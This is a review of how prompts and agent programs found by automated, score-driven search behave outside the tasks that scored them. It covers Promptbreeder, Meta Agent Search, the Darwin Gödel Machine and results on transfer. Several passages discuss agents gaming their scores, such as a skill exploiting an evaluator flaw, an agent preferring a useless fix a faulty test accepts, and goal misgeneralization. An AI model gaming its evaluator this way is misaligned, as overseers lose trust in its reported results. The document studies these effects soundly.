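# How agents and prompts found by evaluator-driven search behave outside the tasks that scored them

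## How search against a score produces prompts and agents

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. How well it does a job depends on its learned parameters, its instructions (the prompt), the tools it can call, and the code that decides when to call the model again and what to do with its output. A model with enough of these tools, instructions, and code to carry out a task in several steps is an agent. At first people wrote prompts and agent code by hand and revised them after reading failed attempts. Evaluator-driven search automates that work. A program writes many candidate prompts or agent programs, tries each one on a set of tasks, and uses the scores to decide what to keep and revise.

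Evaluator-driven search often finds prompts and programs that beat hand-written ones on the tasks used to score them. But the scores usually come from a few dozen or a few hundred tasks, run with one language model, and they measure one thing, such as the share of correct answers. People then want to use the winner on other tasks, with newer models, and where qualities nobody measured matter. The main factors that might determine its behavior there are the evaluator, the general usefulness of the methods the search found, the peculiarities of the benchmark, and the underlying language models. Judging how much each factor matters requires knowing how the search works.

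### The loop and its score

The executor is the language model that does the tasks. The proposer is the language model that writes or edits candidates, and may be the same model or a stronger one. The evaluator is the procedure that scores each candidate, for instance by the percentage of questions answered correctly or the share of software tests passed. The artifact is the prompt or agent program that the search returns.

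The harness is everything around a fixed language model that makes it an agent, including prompts, tools, memory and control code. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) counts the learned parameters as part of the model, and the software and configuration that govern its execution as part of the harness. By this definition, a single prompt is a small harness. The search never changes the parameters of the model inside the harness, so any improvement has to come from giving that model different text and tools, or from calling it more often or in a different order.

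Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, a study of overfitting in harness search, write the loop in a form that fits most of these systems. Take a task $x$ from a task set $D$. The executor $M$, running under harness $H$, produces a trajectory $\tau$, the record of everything it wrote and did. The evaluator turns that into a reward $r(x,\tau)$ between 0 and 1. The score of the harness is the mean reward:

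$$S(H; D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (M,H)}\,[\,r(x,\tau)\,]$$

The outer average runs over tasks. The inner one runs over the executor's random variation from one attempt to the next, which nobody can average out exactly, so the search makes $k$ attempts at each task and works with an estimate:

$$\hat{S}(H) = \frac{1}{k\,|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x, \tau_x^{(j)})$$

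In each round, the proposer receives the current harness and feedback from its runs, then writes new candidates. The evaluator scores them on the same $D$, and whichever of the candidates and the current harness has the highest $\hat{S}$ becomes the next harness. *WHALE* (2026), which combines harness search with model training, uses the same formula with one attempt per task. Its search stage returns the highest-scoring harness in the archive.

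The highest score in a search tends to overstate how good the winning candidate is. Suppose fifty candidates would each answer 80 percent of questions correctly in the long run, and each is tested on its own random batch of 100. The top score will average between 88 and 89 percent, though the candidate that earned it is no better than the rest. When a search keeps the top scorers, some of the improvement it measures is therefore luck.

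The loop also reuses the same tasks. Xia and colleagues call this reuse adaptive because the candidates in one round depend on what earlier rounds measured on those tasks. A task that has shaped a candidate is poor evidence of how that candidate performs on tasks in general, so careful studies divide their tasks into three sets. The search set supplies the scores that guide the search. The validation set is used to choose among the finished candidates and, in the strict case, is hidden from the proposer. The held-out set is used only for the final measurement. Papers do not always use these names for these roles, so readers have to check what each set of scores influenced.

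### Promptbreeder: wording that evolves

In *Promptbreeder*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) tried to get past a plateau in an earlier system, Automatic Prompt Engineer, where prompt quality had levelled off after about three rounds of selection. They kept a varied population of prompts and let the instructions for rewriting them evolve too.

Each member of the population holds two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The executor receives the first task-prompt with the question and writes out some working. It then receives that working with the second task-prompt and gives its final answer. The mutation-prompt takes no part in answering. It is an instruction for rewriting a task-prompt, for example a request to explain the task as a good teacher would to a child. The basic operation joins two pieces of text and lets a language model continue them:

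- new task-prompt = LLM(mutation-prompt + old task-prompt)
- new mutation-prompt = LLM(hyper-mutation prompt + old mutation-prompt)

The hyper-mutation prompt is a fixed request to summarize and improve the instruction that follows. A run then goes like this.

1. A person supplies a one-sentence description of the problem. For GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, it was "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". The program adds a mutation-prompt and a general "thinking style", both drawn at random, and the model's continuation becomes a task-prompt. It repeats this until it has a population of 50.
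2. To score a member, the program draws 100 question-and-answer pairs at random from the training set and counts the correct answers. The accuracy is the member's fitness.
3. Two members meet in a binary tournament, and the one with the higher fitness wins.
4. The program mutates a copy of the winner and overwrites the loser with it.
5. The tournaments continue until fitness on the training questions stops rising, generally after 1,000 to 2,000 fitness evaluations. The fittest member of the whole run then faces the test set.

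For each mutation, the program picks one of nine operators at random. Some reword a single parent. One asks the model for a list of a hundred hints about the problem, without using the parents. Others show the model a list of current prompts, or of earlier top-scoring ones, and have it write the next entry. Another shows the model worked solutions that led to correct answers and asks it to guess the instruction that produced them. Two rewrite the mutation-prompt and then apply it. Mutation-prompts have no fitness score of their own, and one survives when the task-prompts attached to it outscore their competitors.

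One language model acts as both proposer and executor here, and it receives little information about the scores. In preliminary trials, the model failed to interpret fitness values and tended to copy entries from the list, so one operator lists the population in random order without the values. Another lists the prompts from worst to best but deliberately mislabels the order as descending, which made the new prompts more varied. The evaluator therefore shapes the result mainly by eliminating low-scoring prompts. The evaluator also stays fixed because, as Fernando and colleagues point out, their system generates new ways of producing mutants but no new ways of judging them.

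Nothing in the loop checks whether a prompt makes sense. For CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, the starting description wrongly called the questions math word problems, and the best evolved prompts still contained this error.

### Meta Agent Search: agents as programs

Promptbreeder changes the wording of its two prompts but keeps the sequence of calls fixed, with one prompt following the other. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) also searches over the sequence, by making each candidate a program. In its algorithm, Meta Agent Search, the proposer is called the meta agent. It writes a Python function called "forward", which takes a task and returns an answer. The function can do anything Python allows, such as querying the executor several times in different roles, putting the answers to a vote, or looping through criticism and revision.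 A framework of under 100 lines supplies basic operations, such as sending a query to a model.

1. An archive starts out with hand-designed agents. One is chain-of-thought, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers; another criticizes and revises its own answer.
2. The meta agent receives the archive with its scores, a description of the domain, and an instruction to maximize performance by proposing "interestingly new" agents. It replies with its reasoning, a name and the code.
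3. It reviews the proposal twice, looking for lack of novelty and for mistakes in the code.
4. The program runs the new agent on what the paper calls validation data. If the code crashes, the meta agent receives the error message and repairs it, up to five times.
5. The agent enters the archive with its score, high or low, and the next round begins.

The meta agent was a version of GPT-4, and the executor was the cheaper GPT-3.5. Runs lasted 25 rounds on ARC and 30 in the other domains. ARC is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. One run on ARC, including evaluation, cost about $500. The algorithm returns the whole archive, and winners are chosen from it afterwards.

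Weak candidates stay in the archive because later designs may reuse their ideas. On ARC, the third round produced an agent that generated several answers, refined them and combined the best, and later designs mostly built on it. The best agent also combined three ideas about feedback from rounds 5, 11 and 12 that had not scored highly when they first appeared. It writes five candidate solutions as code and drops those that fail on every example grid. It then gathers comments from a simulated human reviewer and three "experts" (on efficiency, readability and simplicity), revises each surviving solution up to three times, and uses a final model call to choose among the top three.

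Unlike Promptbreeder, this design does not eliminate low scorers. It gives the proposer each candidate's code and score as text, and the proposer conditions on both. A capable model can guess from the scores what the evaluator rewards and write candidates to match, so the evaluator can influence a candidate before anyone has run it.

For MGSM, a multilingual set of grade-school math questions, Hu and colleagues used 128 questions for validation and 800 for testing. For ARC, they used 20 puzzles for validation and 60 for testing. The validation scores enter the archive that the meta agent works from, so the validation questions are, strictly speaking, a search set. With 20 puzzles, each one counts for five percentage points. Running each agent five times averages out the executor's randomness but adds no new puzzles. On ARC, Hu and colleagues also scored every discovered agent on the test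 set and used test accuracy to pick the three agents they later ran on other language models. The test set therefore served as a validation set for that choice, and the three agents' original test scores are biased somewhat upward because the agents were selected for high scores.

### From prompts to whole harnesses

The range of things a search may edit has grown since then. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes three generations: hand-built harnesses, automated search over prompts and workflows, and systems that rewrite the harness's running code. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) edits only prompts, but its proposer works from the record of a run and written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages, as well as a score. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent is both the proposer and the artifact. It analyzes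 its own benchmark logs, picks a feature to add, and edits its own code around a frozen model. Each new version is tested on 10 coding tasks, then on 50 more if it passes, and on one benchmark the strongest go on to 200. The agent cannot alter the archive or the rule that picks parents. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) searches over complete harness code, including retrieval, memory and prompt construction, and a typical run tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the same model does the tasks and proposes edits to its harness, while the evaluator and the benchmark protocol stay fixed.

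The flow of information from the scored tasks to the proposer has grown even faster. Lee and colleagues estimate that earlier text optimizers produced at most about 26,000 tokens (word fragments) of context per evaluation, compared with up to 10 million in their own most demanding setting. Their proposer can open the source code, scores and logs of every earlier candidate. Richer feedback helps the proposer make more targeted repairs, but it also gives it more chances to pick up details specific to those tasks. Keeping task sets separate therefore matters more. Lee and colleagues never show the proposer test results. Agrawal and colleagues split their training data in two. The reflecting model works from one part, and the search returns the prompt with the best average score on the other. The second part is not quite a strict validation set, because its scores also decide which prompts the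 search revises next.

### Five ways of leaving the scored tasks

The score $S(H;D)$ depends on the tasks $D$, the executor $M$ and the reward $r$ as well as the harness $H$. An artifact is used outside the conditions of its search when the tasks, executor or reward changes. This can happen in five ways, which the literature often groups together as "generalization".

1. New items from the same benchmark. The 800 MGSM test questions are an example. Another is the legal-work benchmark Harvey LAB, which Xia and colleagues divide into 120 tasks for the search and 40 for testing.
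2. Another benchmark in the same subject. Xia and colleagues search on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where an agent works at a command line, and then run the harness unchanged on SWE-bench Verified, where it fixes bugs in existing software projects. Both are programming, but the task descriptions and the surroundings differ.
3. Another subject. Hu and colleagues took agents from the math search and ran them on reading comprehension.
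4. Another executor. The artifact and the tasks stay the same and a different language model does the work. Zhang and colleagues ran their search with one Claude model and then put other models into the finished agent.
5. Respects in which nobody scored the behavior. The tasks and the executor may all be the old ones, and only the question changes: how much computation the agent uses, say, or whether it damages files on the way to a correct answer. Hu and colleagues optimized performance alone and named cost, latency and robustness as aims for later work. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety or robustness, repeated self-modification could amplify misaligned behavior from one generation to the next.

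In the first four cases the raw score on the new tasks says little, since the new tasks may simply be easier or the new executor better. The useful quantity is the gain over the harness $H_0$ from which the search started, with both harnesses facing the same tasks and the same executor:

$$G(H; D') = S(H; D') - S(H_0; D')$$

An artifact transfers to $D'$ to the extent that it keeps this gain there. For unscored behavior, the comparison needs a measure other than $r$.

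New items from the same benchmark are the weakest of these tests, because they share their source, authors, answer format and evaluator with the search set. They can expose an artifact that contains memorized answers or won by luck on a small sample, but not one that relies on something true of the whole benchmark. For example, if every answer in a set of math questions is a whole number, a prompt that tells the executor to round its result will raise scores about as much on new questions from that set as on the search set, but it will lower them on a benchmark with fractional answers. New items also cannot expose reliance on a flaw in the evaluator. If the marking program accepts any response that contains the right number, an agent that lists several numbers will score higher on both old and new items.

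Xia and colleagues compared their own method with four earlier ones. The methods performed similarly on new tasks from the benchmark used in the search, but differed on other benchmarks.

The remaining cases cannot be neatly ordered by difficulty, because moving to another subject can change less than moving to another benchmark in the same subject. A move from multiple-choice math to multiple-choice science keeps the answer format and the marking, while two programming benchmarks can differ in their tools, the length of their tasks and how their tests decide success. One therefore has to look at which parts of the set-up changed.

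## The view that the evaluator is the agent's real objective

The evaluator is the obvious first explanation for how a discovered agent behaves outside its scored tasks. It stays fixed while the search rewrites prompts and code, and its scores determine which rewrites are kept. After hundreds of rounds of selection, it seems natural to say that the surviving agent's objective is the score, and to expect it to act accordingly wherever people use it.

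### The case for the view

Fernando and colleagues let Promptbreeder evolve its mutation rules but not its evaluator. *Self-Harness* has a stricter rule for accepting changes. Its program runs every proposed edit on two sets of tasks, and an edit enters the harness only if the pass rate falls on neither set and rises on at least one. The proposer receives information about failures on the first set but no run records from the second. The paper calls the second set held-out, but it serves as a validation set.

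The idea has a theoretical ancestor in which the evaluator's authority is complete. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites. It starts with a utility function $u$, such as the expected sum of rewards over the rest of its life, and with axioms describing its hardware, its initial code and its environment. One subroutine searches for proofs, and the machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that

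$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present code and go on searching})$$

A Gödel machine may also replace its utility function $u$, but only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old $u$. Every later version therefore depends on a series of proofs, the first of which used the original utility function. The recent Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from this design but tests changes on benchmarks instead of proving that they are improvements.

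Experiments also suggest that changing the evaluator changes what a search finds. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) let coding agents rewrite a simulated household robot's skills for 123 rounds. The objects the robot needed started out of its cameras' view, and at first the agents kept adjusting how the robot ranked visible look-alikes. After people repaired the evaluator so that it reported that the target was not visible from any camera, the agents requested a model for choosing viewpoints and built a skill for looking around. Raising the proposer's reasoning effort had no apparent effect. Wang concludes that the selection side of the loop, rather than the proposer, determined what the loop learned.

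That was one long run without a control, and its "selection side" includes memory, acceptance tests and the wording of instructions. The wording seems to have mattered a good deal. One paragraph warning that the loop rejects narrow repairs coincided with two rounds in which the proposers declined every problem offered. This is evidence that the proposer's whole setup has an influence, and the score is only one part of that setup.

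Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Who evaluates the evaluator*, using a search that periodically replaces its evaluator with a better one. A new evaluator barely changed the ranking of candidates when the researchers kept the old evaluator's scores, but it re-ranked the candidates and changed the course of the search when they erased those scores.

### Who states it

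Iacob and colleagues also come closest to stating the view outright. They write that the test "does not merely measure progress, it defines it", and they compare the agent to a student who studies only for a particular exam. But their argument is that a search stalls once its test can no longer tell the candidates apart, as theirs did under a fixed evaluation. How the agent behaves outside the tasks that scored it is a separate question.

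Other authors use similar language about the search as a whole. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) calls the evaluator the proxy that "the system actually optimizes" in place of true research quality. That system has eight components, including the agents, their permissions, their starting state and the evaluator itself. The claim that the system optimizes a proxy does not establish the objective of any agent inside it or any artifact it returns.

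In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". They acknowledge that in their classification they take the objective as given and do not ask whether it is still the right one. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that every loop in which agents revise their own skills rests on the hidden assumption that a reliable metric already exists. Loops still depend on a reliable metric when the evaluator itself evolves. In the systems that *VeriEvolve* (2026) reviews, people or programs check each improved evaluator against something external, such as a benchmark, a formal verifier or human judgment.

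In its strong form, the view holds that the agent returned by the search has the score as its goal and pursues it everywhere. Writers more often assume this than argue for it, often through loose wording, as when "the search optimized the benchmark" becomes "the agent optimizes the benchmark". Using a fixed evaluator does not imply a belief about the agent's goals. *Self-Harness* holds the model and the evaluator constant as an ordinary experimental control, so that any change in the run records can be attributed to the harness.

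### Three claims

To call the evaluator the agent's objective is to run together three claims that need separate evidence:

- **Retention:** the score explains why the search kept this artifact and dropped others.
- **Prediction:** the score tells us what the artifact will do in new cases, namely whatever would score highest there.
- **Pursuit:** the agent represents the score in some form and chooses its actions in order to raise it.

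Retention, the claim that the search kept an agent because it scored well, is close to true by construction, with some allowance for luck. It can be true even if the other two claims, that the agent pursues the score and that the score predicts its behavior elsewhere, are false. The best prompt that Promptbreeder found for GSM8K without worked examples was the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark. Google's PaLM 2-L model answered 83.9 percent of the test questions correctly with this prompt, and 80.2 percent with a rival system's prompt to take a deep breath and work step by step. The prompt won because of its accuracy on training questions. But it contains nothing about accuracy or marking, so if the agent pursues a score, that aim must come from the model. The 83.9 percent result also doesn't show how the prompt would affect the model's answer to a question about contract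 law.

Predicting that an agent will give the highest-scoring answer is also different from claiming that it pursues a high score. A pocket calculator gives the highest-scoring answer to new sums without pursuing any goal. An agent that wants a high score but misunderstands how it is marked will fail to get one.

Testing whether an agent pursues its score requires cases where the score and the task diverge. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. It need not contain an explicit representation of reward. A coding agent might have to choose between a correct repair that a faulty test rejects and a useless one that the test accepts, but ordinary benchmark tasks rarely offer that choice. Exploiting a faulty score is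 also weaker evidence of pursuit than it looks, since a skill can acquire the habit simply because versions with it passed. This could explain why a skill in Wang's experiment learned to park the robot at the exact edge of what the evaluator wrongly counted as reachable.

The Gödel machine is a design for which all three claims would hold. Its utility function is part of its own code, and it checks every change against that function before making it. Its proofs concern expected utility over its remaining lifetime, so they cover situations it has not yet encountered, provided that the axioms are true. In Promptbreeder and its successors, the evaluator is separate from the prompt or agent, and the evidence comes from a sample of finished runs instead of a proof.

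Even the Gödel machine can rewrite itself into a program that satisfies its utility function but no longer uses it. Schmidhuber points out that in some dull environments, repeating one action forever, as fast as possible, earns the most reward. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

### Artifacts that tie

Suppose someone wants an agent that reads an invoice and returns the amount due. The search set has ten invoices, and the evaluator checks whether the output exactly matches the correct amount. Artifact A returns the number next to the words "amount due". Artifact B returns the last number on the page. On all ten invoices these are the same number, so both artifacts score 10 out of 10.

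Suppose the eleventh invoice ends with the supplier's telephone number. A returns $240, and B returns the telephone number. If the invoice is instead in German and ends with the total, B is right and A finds nothing. A and B got the same scores on the first ten invoices, so those scores can't show which artifact is better.

According to the underdetermination argument, a rule that looks only at scores cannot choose between candidates A and B when $\hat{S}(A) = \hat{S}(B)$, so something else must decide, such as the order in which the proposer wrote them, a preference for shorter code, or a coin toss. *Self-Harness* requires a strict rise on one of its two task sets, so a tie leaves the existing harness in place. Schmidhuber discusses a version of his machine that replaces "better" with "at least as good", so it may adopt a change that is provably no worse. The two versions have the same utility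 function but can end up with different code.

A perfect score on the search set is logically compatible with any set of answers to questions outside it. For 20 new yes-or-no questions, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible sets of answers. Half of these sets have the right answer to any given question, so if a perfect scorer were equally likely to produce each set, we could learn nothing from its score about whether it would get the next question right.

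Candidates whose scores differ by less than the executor's random variation are effectively tied, even if their scores are not equal. When Wang repeated the trials in which an old and a new version of a skill had given different results, nearly half of the differences did not reappear.

In some runs, Promptbreeder evolved worked examples together with the two task-prompts. The examples had most of the effect on accuracy, so the score left the prompts largely free to change, and Fernando and colleagues found that they often drifted into nonsense. After 1,600 mutations on AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, one surviving pair of prompts read "The mutant" and "mutant".

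Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, tested how much an agent's work can vary when the scorer and model are fixed. A coding agent improved programs for six tasks, including packing circles into a square and matching product records. The only planned difference between conditions was a short statement of values in the agent's instruction file. One version favored openness to change and asked for bold transformations over safe adjustments. Another favored conservation, the opposite value in the psychological theory they used. Two other conditions had either no values statement or irrelevant text of similar length. Each condition had ten runs per task.

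The agents wrote programs with different algorithms, and the held-out scores differed too. On a programming-contest problem, every openness run beat every conservation run. Across all six tasks, an openness run was 58 percentage points more likely to outscore a conservation run than to score below it. The irrelevant text made no detectable difference overall.

The effect came partly from the protocol, which instructed the agent to choose the change that most advanced its values. The agent also decided what to save, so the scorer had less influence than it has in a strict tournament. The programs differed in the scores the agent could see, so the experiment does not show that artifacts with tied scores diverge. It does show that the scorer, the task and the model together did not fully determine what was built, and that a few lines of text determined some of the rest.

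### Where there is no score to maximize

The invoice evaluator needs a correct amount to compare with. If a user asks the invoice agent whether a late fee is fair, no reference answer exists, so the comparison either cannot run or gives every response zero. In both cases, no single response maximizes the score.

Even if nobody has scored the agent on a particular arithmetic question, the question has a right answer, so there is a fact about which response would score highest. For the late fee, however, there is no such fact until someone extends the evaluator, perhaps with a panel of readers or a language model as judge. Two extensions could give identical scores on every invoice ever printed and different scores on the fee. Nothing in the search distinguished between them, so the agent it produced cannot count as aiming at one rather than the other.

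### The defender's reply

A defender can answer that the search doesn't draw artifacts at random from all the logically possible ones. Tasks resemble each other, and a method that works on many of them usually works for a reason that also applies to the next. Language models also tend to write ordinary, fairly simple procedures. A short program can't hold a table of memorized answers, so if it scores well, it probably uses a method that works more generally.

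The prediction claim holds as a rule of thumb for tasks from the same source, because a good score on a large, varied search set is evidence of how an artifact will do on similar tasks. An artifact that fails on one task in ten has a 35 percent chance of a perfect score on ten tasks, but only about a 0.003 percent chance on a hundred. With fifty such artifacts, the chance that any of them gets a perfect score on a hundred tasks is at most about 0.13 percent, as long as nobody wrote them with those tasks in mind.

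The million possible sets of answers also show only that the score alone does not determine the next answer, not that the next answer is unpredictable. A similar dispute concerns how many different motivations are compatible with good behavior during a neural network's training. In a comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a reader objected that such counting arguments are invalid unless they specify which networks training is likely to produce. The same objection applies to counting sets of answers.

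But the reply concedes the main point, because its predictions about new tasks rest on premises that don't come from the evaluator. One is that new tasks resemble old ones. If no invoice in the source ends with a telephone number, artifact B will pass every test drawn from it, however many there are. The other is that the search favors simple artifacts, but the formula for $S(H;D)$ has no term for simplicity. *Self-Harness* gets small edits because it requires its proposer to make them. In Wang's loop, failures led to new rules but never to the removal of old ones, and the skill for finding a region such as "the top shelf" grew to about three thousand lines with 33 adjustable thresholds. One version passed every test in round 36 and worked well in use, but the problem came back later as the robot's programs and viewpoints changed.

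A preference for simplicity can also favor the wrong artifact. For example, "return the last number on the page" is a shorter rule than "find the words 'amount due' and return the number beside them".

### What carries over from trained networks

AI safety researchers had already studied much of this problem in neural networks whose parameters change during training. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes the base objective, which is the standard that training applies, from the mesa-objective, which is what a trained network may itself search for ways to achieve. The paper argues that the two can differ. Papers on "goal misgeneralization" in 2022 gave examples. In one, an agent learned a platform game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. Getting the coin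 and getting to the end had earned the same reward throughout training, just as the two invoice rules earned the same score.

That part of the argument also applies to prompts and code, because it depends only on selection by results. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model*, an essay on what training might lead AI systems to want, argues that several quite different motivations would all produce behavior that reinforcement learning favors. The follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. Neither point requires that what is selected be a set of weights.

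Turner's argument applies less well to evaluator-driven search. It concerns model-free policy-gradient training, which adjusts a network's parameters so that actions followed by reward become more likely. The network never has to read its reward. A proposer like the one in ADAS does read the scores, and it could write "do whatever passes the tests" into the next prompt. This makes it easier to produce an agent that pursues its score than it is in the setting Turner had in mind.

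*Self improvement executors are not goal maximizers*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, applies the skeptical argument to systems that build other systems. Its thesis is that agents carry out adaptations that happened to achieve a goal and do not maximize the goal itself, so giving a goal to a system that builds others does not ensure that its products will share it. The post reports no experiment, and language models weaken one of its premises because they can take up a goal stated in words. The rest of the argument still holds in ADAS, where the instruction to maximize performance goes to the proposer and the resulting agent receives only what the proposer wrote into it.

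*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a state that an agent acts to bring about from a metric of its success, and observes that once training has ended, an agent only continues to choose actions. A finished prompt or program likewise runs without the evaluator and receives no further scores. Some artifacts include a partial substitute for the evaluator. For instance, the best ARC agent from the ADAS search checks its solutions against the example grids, but this does not show how the benchmark will mark its final answer.

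Engineers can read prompts and code, unlike weights, so they can look for a line that mentions the score or opens the test files. But the agent also includes a model, which may have learned in training to pass whatever tests it can find. The search doesn't change the model's weights, so the agent can have this tendency even if its prompts and code never refer to a score.

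## The view that search discovers generally useful methods

Hu and colleagues argue that a discovered agent's method may explain how it behaves on other tasks, because a method that works on many tasks usually works for a reason. On their account, Meta Agent Search finds design patterns, such as sampling several answers, criticizing them, refining them and combining the best. Each pattern corrects a kind of mistake that language models make in many subjects, so an agent built from it should do better wherever that mistake is common. On this view, the search tasks mainly provide a place to find these patterns, and the evaluator's scores help identify them.

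### Why a method would carry over

In the simplest pattern, a program asks the executor the same question five times and returns the most common answer. If the executor understands the question but sometimes slips in the arithmetic, so that each answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, at least three of the five will be right about 68 percent of the time. If the wrong answers differ from one another, two right ones will often be enough. The calculation is the same for any subject. But if the executor believes something false, and gives the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the right one 40 percent of the time, the vote will be right only 32 percent of the time. This is worse than asking once, because voting strengthens whichever answer the executor already favors. Criticism and refinement also help only if the executor is better at spotting its mistakes than at avoiding them.

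Hu and colleagues use a similar distinction to explain why their searches helped more on some benchmarks than on others. On the math benchmark MGSM, the best discovered agent beat the best hand-designed one by 14.4 percentage points. On DROP, a reading benchmark scored by word overlap with the reference answer (F1), the margin was 13.6 points. It was only 3.7 points on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and 3.0 on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. They suggest that GPT-3.5 had enough knowledge for the math and reading questions and that its errors there were mostly miscalculations or fabrications, which a better design can catch, while on the other two benchmarks it often lacked the knowledge. The GPQA scores fit this explanation, since GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought answered 29.2 percent correctly, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among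 four options.

So the account predicts that a discovered agent will do better on tasks where the executor makes the same kinds of mistakes as on the search set, but not necessarily on other tasks.

Another reason to expect general methods is that the meta agent can draw on published research, which has little to do with the search set. Its prompt describes it as deeply familiar with the literature on agents and encourages it to borrow from academic papers. Researchers had published many of the patterns in this literature because they worked on several tasks. When Hu and colleagues started the search with an empty archive, it still found agents that beat every hand-designed one in all four domains. On math, the agent found this way scored 67.5 percent, against 53.4 percent for the one found when the archive started with existing designs. GPT-4 could evidently supply good designs without being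 shown any. Lee and colleagues likewise expect coding models to write reusable procedures rather than lists of hard-coded answers.

Some of the hand-designed agents use just one of these patterns, and their scores fit this account poorly. On MGSM, plain chain-of-thought scored 28.0 percent. Combining the answers from five samples scored 28.2, and repeated criticism and refinement scored 27.5, so neither pattern made much difference on its own. Only a debate among models with different roles did much better, at 39.0. The best discovered agent's 53.4 percent may come from the way it combines such patterns, from its roles and wording, or from extra model calls. The experiments compare whole agents, so they can't separate these explanations.

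### The math agents on other tasks

To test whether the designs were general, Hu and colleagues took the top three agents from the MGSM search and ran them unchanged on seven other benchmarks, four of them also math, with GPT-3.5 still as the executor. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for DROP, which is scored by F1. The meta agent chose the agents' names, and the tasks are all text even where a name includes "multimodal".

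| Benchmark | Best of seven hand-designed agents | Dynamic Role-Playing Architecture | Structured Multimodal Feedback Loop | Interactive Multimodal Feedback Loop | Best agent from a search on this benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (math, searched) | 39.0 | 53.4 | 50.2 | 47.4 | 53.4 |
| GSM8K (math) | 43.6 | 69.5 | 64.5 | 64.9 | – |
| GSM-Hard (math) | 18.0 | 31.2 | 30.1 | 27.6 | – |
| SVAMP (math) | 78.5 | 81.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 | – |
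| ASDiv (math) | 89.2 | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.8 | – |
| DROP (reading) | 65.8 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 71.9 | 79.4 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 65.9 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 64.8 | 69.6 |
| GPQA (science) | 31.6 | 28.6 | 28.7 | 29.9 | 34.6 |

All three agents transferred well within math, each beating all seven hand-designed agents on all four new benchmarks. The best discovered agent's margins on SVAMP and ASDiv were only 4.1 and 2.6 points, but GPT-3.5 already got most of those questions right. The agent made 24 percent fewer errors than the best hand-designed agent on MGSM, 46 percent fewer on GSM8K, 16 percent fewer on GSM-Hard, 19 percent fewer on SVAMP and 24 percent fewer on ASDiv, so its relative improvement on the easy benchmarks was much like that on the others.

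For the three benchmarks outside math, there is a more demanding comparison, because Hu and colleagues also ran a separate search on each. Let $T$ be the transferred agent, $N$ the best agent from a search on the new benchmark $D'$, and $B$ the best hand-designed agent there. The retained share of the gain is

$$R = \frac{S(T; D') - S(B; D')}{S(N; D') - S(B; D')}$$

On DROP, the best transferred agent keeps 6.1 of the 13.6 points, or 45 percent. On MMLU it keeps 1.1 of 3.7 points, or 30 percent. On GPQA it keeps nothing, because all three transferred agents score below the best hand-designed one.

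These shares are on the high side because they use whichever of the three agents did best on each new benchmark. Someone choosing an agent for a new task wouldn't know which one that was. The agent with the highest MGSM score, Dynamic Role-Playing Architecture, keeps 4.6 of the 13.6 points on DROP, or 34 percent. On MMLU it scores 62.4 percent, below all seven hand-designed agents, although the intervals overlap. On GPQA it beats only one of the seven. The agent with the lowest MGSM score of the three did best on both DROP and GPQA.

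The MMLU and GPQA results are too noisy to be strong evidence for or against this view. Each MMLU score has a 95 percent interval of more than three points on either side, so neither the 1.1 points retained nor the 3.7 points gained by searching on MMLU itself clearly differs from zero. The 3.0 points on GPQA don't clearly differ from zero either. The GPQA test set had only 166 questions, which each agent answered five times. The reported interval of about three points is what 830 separate questions would give. If GPT-3.5 tended to repeat its answers, the uncertainty about performance on other science questions would be closer to seven points.

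The DROP result is better supported. All three transferred agents beat all seven hand-designed ones by at least 4.6 points. The reported intervals, at less than one point either way, look too narrow for 800 questions. They imply a standard deviation of only about 13 points between questions, on a measure that gives 100 for an exact answer and 0 for a wrong number. But a gain of 6.1 points would probably still exceed the noise if the intervals were three points either way.

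DROP also provides the best evidence in the set for the general-methods view. Hu and colleagues compared their agents with a prompt optimizer that revised wording separately for each benchmark. With wording fitted to DROP, the optimizer scored 69.1. The three math agents scored higher, between 70.4 and 71.9, even though no DROP score had influenced their structure.

The paper claims more than these results support. Its abstract reports that discovered agents consistently "maintain superior performance even when transferred across domains and models", and the main text repeats the claim for a table that includes DROP and MMLU but omits GPQA. An appendix adds GPQA and says more cautiously that the math agents outperform the hand-designed agents on DROP and MMLU and match them on GPQA. But on MMLU, only one of the three agents outperformed the best hand-designed agent. The claim of consistent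 superiority holds for math and DROP.

### Model calls, selection and distance

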